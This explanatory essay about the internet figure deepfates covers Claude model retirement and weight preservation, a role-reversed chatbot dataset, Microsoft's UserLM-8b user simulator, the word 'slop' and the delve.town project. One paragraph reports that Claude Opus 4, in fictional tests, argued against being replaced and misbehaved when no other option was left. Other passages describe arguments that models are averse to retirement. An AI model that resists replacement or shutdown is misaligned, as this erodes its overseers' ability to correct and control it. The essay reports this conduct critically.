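deepfates and Anima Labs also built Claude Lives, a service for talking to Claude 3 Sonnet after its retirement. deepfates calls it the only way left to do so. Sonnet is a closed model, so a service like this can last only as long as some company with access to its files is willing to run them.

In October 2025 a LessWrong user wrote a memorial for another model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic was about to retire. A reader objected that nobody was dying. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a company that keeps the file can run the same model again. The reader compared retirement to an easily reversed coma, and thought it odd to mourn a model when so many humans really are gone. They also suspected that some people in janus's circle enjoyed putting models into emotionally intense situations.

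The memorial's author answered that they hadn't called it a death. They added that a family would still miss someone who chose to be frozen in the hope of a cure, even if everyone was sure the cure would come.

The reader is right about the model, but the author is right that people had reason to mourn. If a friend moves somewhere with no telephone or post, it is reasonable to be sad and to throw a party before they go, even though the friend is fine. The mourners had lost the chance to talk to Sonnet, even though its file was still in storage.

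The reader's argument also depended on Anthropic keeping the file, which the reader had only bet on, at odds of two to one. The reader won the bet a few weeks later, when Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their retirement and record any preferences they express, though it didn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about being retired. Its requests included more help for users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic then published a support page for them.

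Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it runs. Anima Labs disputes part of this. It argues that Anthropic would need to do very little work to let Amazon cloud customers run an old model on dedicated computers they have paid for in advance. It also notes that when Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.6, the model was more popular than many newer ones on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. This second argument is weaker. Popularity shows that an old model earns money, but most of its users would presumably have paid for a newer Claude instead, which could run on the same computers.

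Anima Labs adds that its own people and people from Upward Spiral, where deepfates works, have publicly offered to help set up a foundation to look after old models. Such a foundation would suit the aims of Claude Lives and make it more secure if a company agreed to hand over its files.

Anthropic has since made one large exception. It retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. In its retirement interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings" with the public, so the company gave it a newsletter. Staff read the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic made no such commitment for other models, and it retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August. In the newer version of *Model deprecations*, available by late November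 2026, Anthropic said it hoped to make past models public again "at some point".

So old Claude models are fairly safe from deletion, but most of them are also unavailable. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about digital minds, welcomes the promise as a precedent but argues that the case that preservation directly helps the models is weaker than it first seems. One possible reason is that models, if they have experiences at all, presumably have them while they are running, and a file in storage isn't running. Keeping the file helps the model only if somebody eventually runs it again.

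The funeral's co-hosts go much further than deepfates has. Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring models is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. If a model's files survive, the main permanent loss is the time people would have spent talking with it and doing research on it.

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) makes a bolder case on behalf of Anima Labs, though the lab's founders hadn't reviewed the essay. Starlight reports that many older Claude models show strong aversion to the idea of their own retirement, and that newer ones show much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, in ways that damage them. This is hard to test, because if distress is a sign of harm and calm is a sign of deeper harm, it isn't clear what response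 would show that a model is fine.

A better argument doesn't depend on whether models feel anything. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, usually by ethical means, but misbehaved when the test left it no other option. A model that acts to avoid being shut down is dangerous even if it feels no fear. Anthropic is responding partly by training models to take retirement more calmly and partly by making retirement less alarming. Starlight doubts that calm produced this way is healthy. deepfates has no known view on that, or on whether retirement wrongs a model.

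### You are the assistant now

People at the funeral spoke of Sonnet as a friend, but most conversations with a chatbot are closer to giving orders. In *You are the assistant now*, the label-swapping experiment, deepfates had the human receive the orders instead.

The source data was a set of ChatGPT conversations, probably WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in return for free access. In August 2025 deepfates uploaded several reversed versions of it, the largest with 511,000 entries.

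If a person typed "write a poem about my cat, make it funny" and ChatGPT replied "Of course! What is your cat's name?", the original data would label the first line "user" and the second "assistant". With the labels reversed, the assistant asks for a poem and the user asks for the cat's name.

When developers fine-tune a chat model, they usually train it to predict only the words under the assistant label, and use everything else as context. After the swap, the words under that label are the ones people typed, such as homework questions, orders to make something shorter and complaints that the last answer was wrong. The person also speaks first in almost every ChatGPT conversation, so the new model learns to speak first. It therefore copies its demands from us, and they don't reveal a secret wish to be waited on.

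The experiment works well as a joke because it lets people experience taking instructions from someone who explains very little and rarely says thank you. But deepfates retrained a small model for this purpose, so we can't infer from it how easily a large commercial assistant would stop being polite.

Microsoft Research had a more practical aim for UserLM-8b, released later in 2025, which was to simulate users for testing assistants. Companies like to test their assistants on simulated users, which are cheaper than real ones, and they usually have another assistant play the user. Marie (2025) explains in *Generate Better Synthetic Datasets with a "User" LLM* that these simulated users are "assistants in disguise", too cooperative, formal and focused on the task. Real people forget to mention things and change their minds.

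The Microsoft researchers, who also used WildChat, found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, and that their own model, UserLM-8b, behaved more like a person. They then had GPT-4o work through maths and coding problems in conversation with simulated users. It succeeded 74.6 percent of the time when an assistant played the user and 57.4 percent of the time when UserLM-8b did, so the easier test with an assistant had overstated GPT-4o's performance.

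This gives deepfates' joke a serious use, because anyone who wants to know how people and models get along has to study the people's half of the conversation too. But the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when most people were new to chatbots. People have had a lot of practice since then, so a model of how they typed in those years will gradually become a worse guide to how they type.

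### Slop

deepfates doesn't welcome everything that models produce. In May 2024 they posted that they were watching "slop" become the standard word for unwanted AI-generated content, as "spam" had for unwanted email, and predicted that it would end up in the dictionary. Simon Willison quoted the post on his blog the next day and sharpened the definition. For Willison, slop is material that someone generates mindlessly and then pushes on people who never asked for it. He told the Guardian that month that he hoped the word would help people see that publishing unreviewed AI text is bad behaviour. Scientific American has credited deepfates with popularising the term, but it was Willison who turned a remark about language into a rule of manners, so deepfates is probably right to give him most of the credit.

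By this definition, AI-generated work isn't always slop. The AI-generated mock Latin chant at the funeral wasn't slop, because the 200 people there had chosen to come. It would have been slop if deepfates had emailed it to 200 strangers. The short films in the style of Twin Peaks aren't slop either, at least for anyone who went looking for them.

The definition sensibly puts the responsibility on whoever publishes the material. It is less useful for judging how things are going over time, because less material would also count as slop if people got used to the AI pictures in their feeds.

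### delve.town

In most of these projects, a person or a crowd interacts with one model. In 2026 deepfates described delve.town, a more ambitious project, as prototyping a society of humans and AI. No known public account explains who takes part or what rules they follow, so delve.town is better evidence of what deepfates hopes for than of whether such a society can work.

People build prototypes to find out what breaks, and in a society of people and AIs, punishment might well be the first thing to fail. Online communities keep order mainly by banning people, which works because people mind leaving and find it a nuisance to come back under another name. Whoever runs an AI member can start a hundred copies of it in a minute, and none of them has to mind being banned. Voting has the same problem, since a person with a hundred copies would have a hundred votes.

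Members could also disappear through no fault of their own. If a regular ran on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the town would have no say in when Anthropic retired the model, which it plans to do on 22 January 2027. The town could move the regular's name and memories to a newer model, but the neighbours might not agree that it was still the same person.

In both cases the town's rules would have to cover people outside the conversation. A ban would have to apply to the person running the copies, and a promise to keep a member around would mean little unless the company that owns the model agreed.
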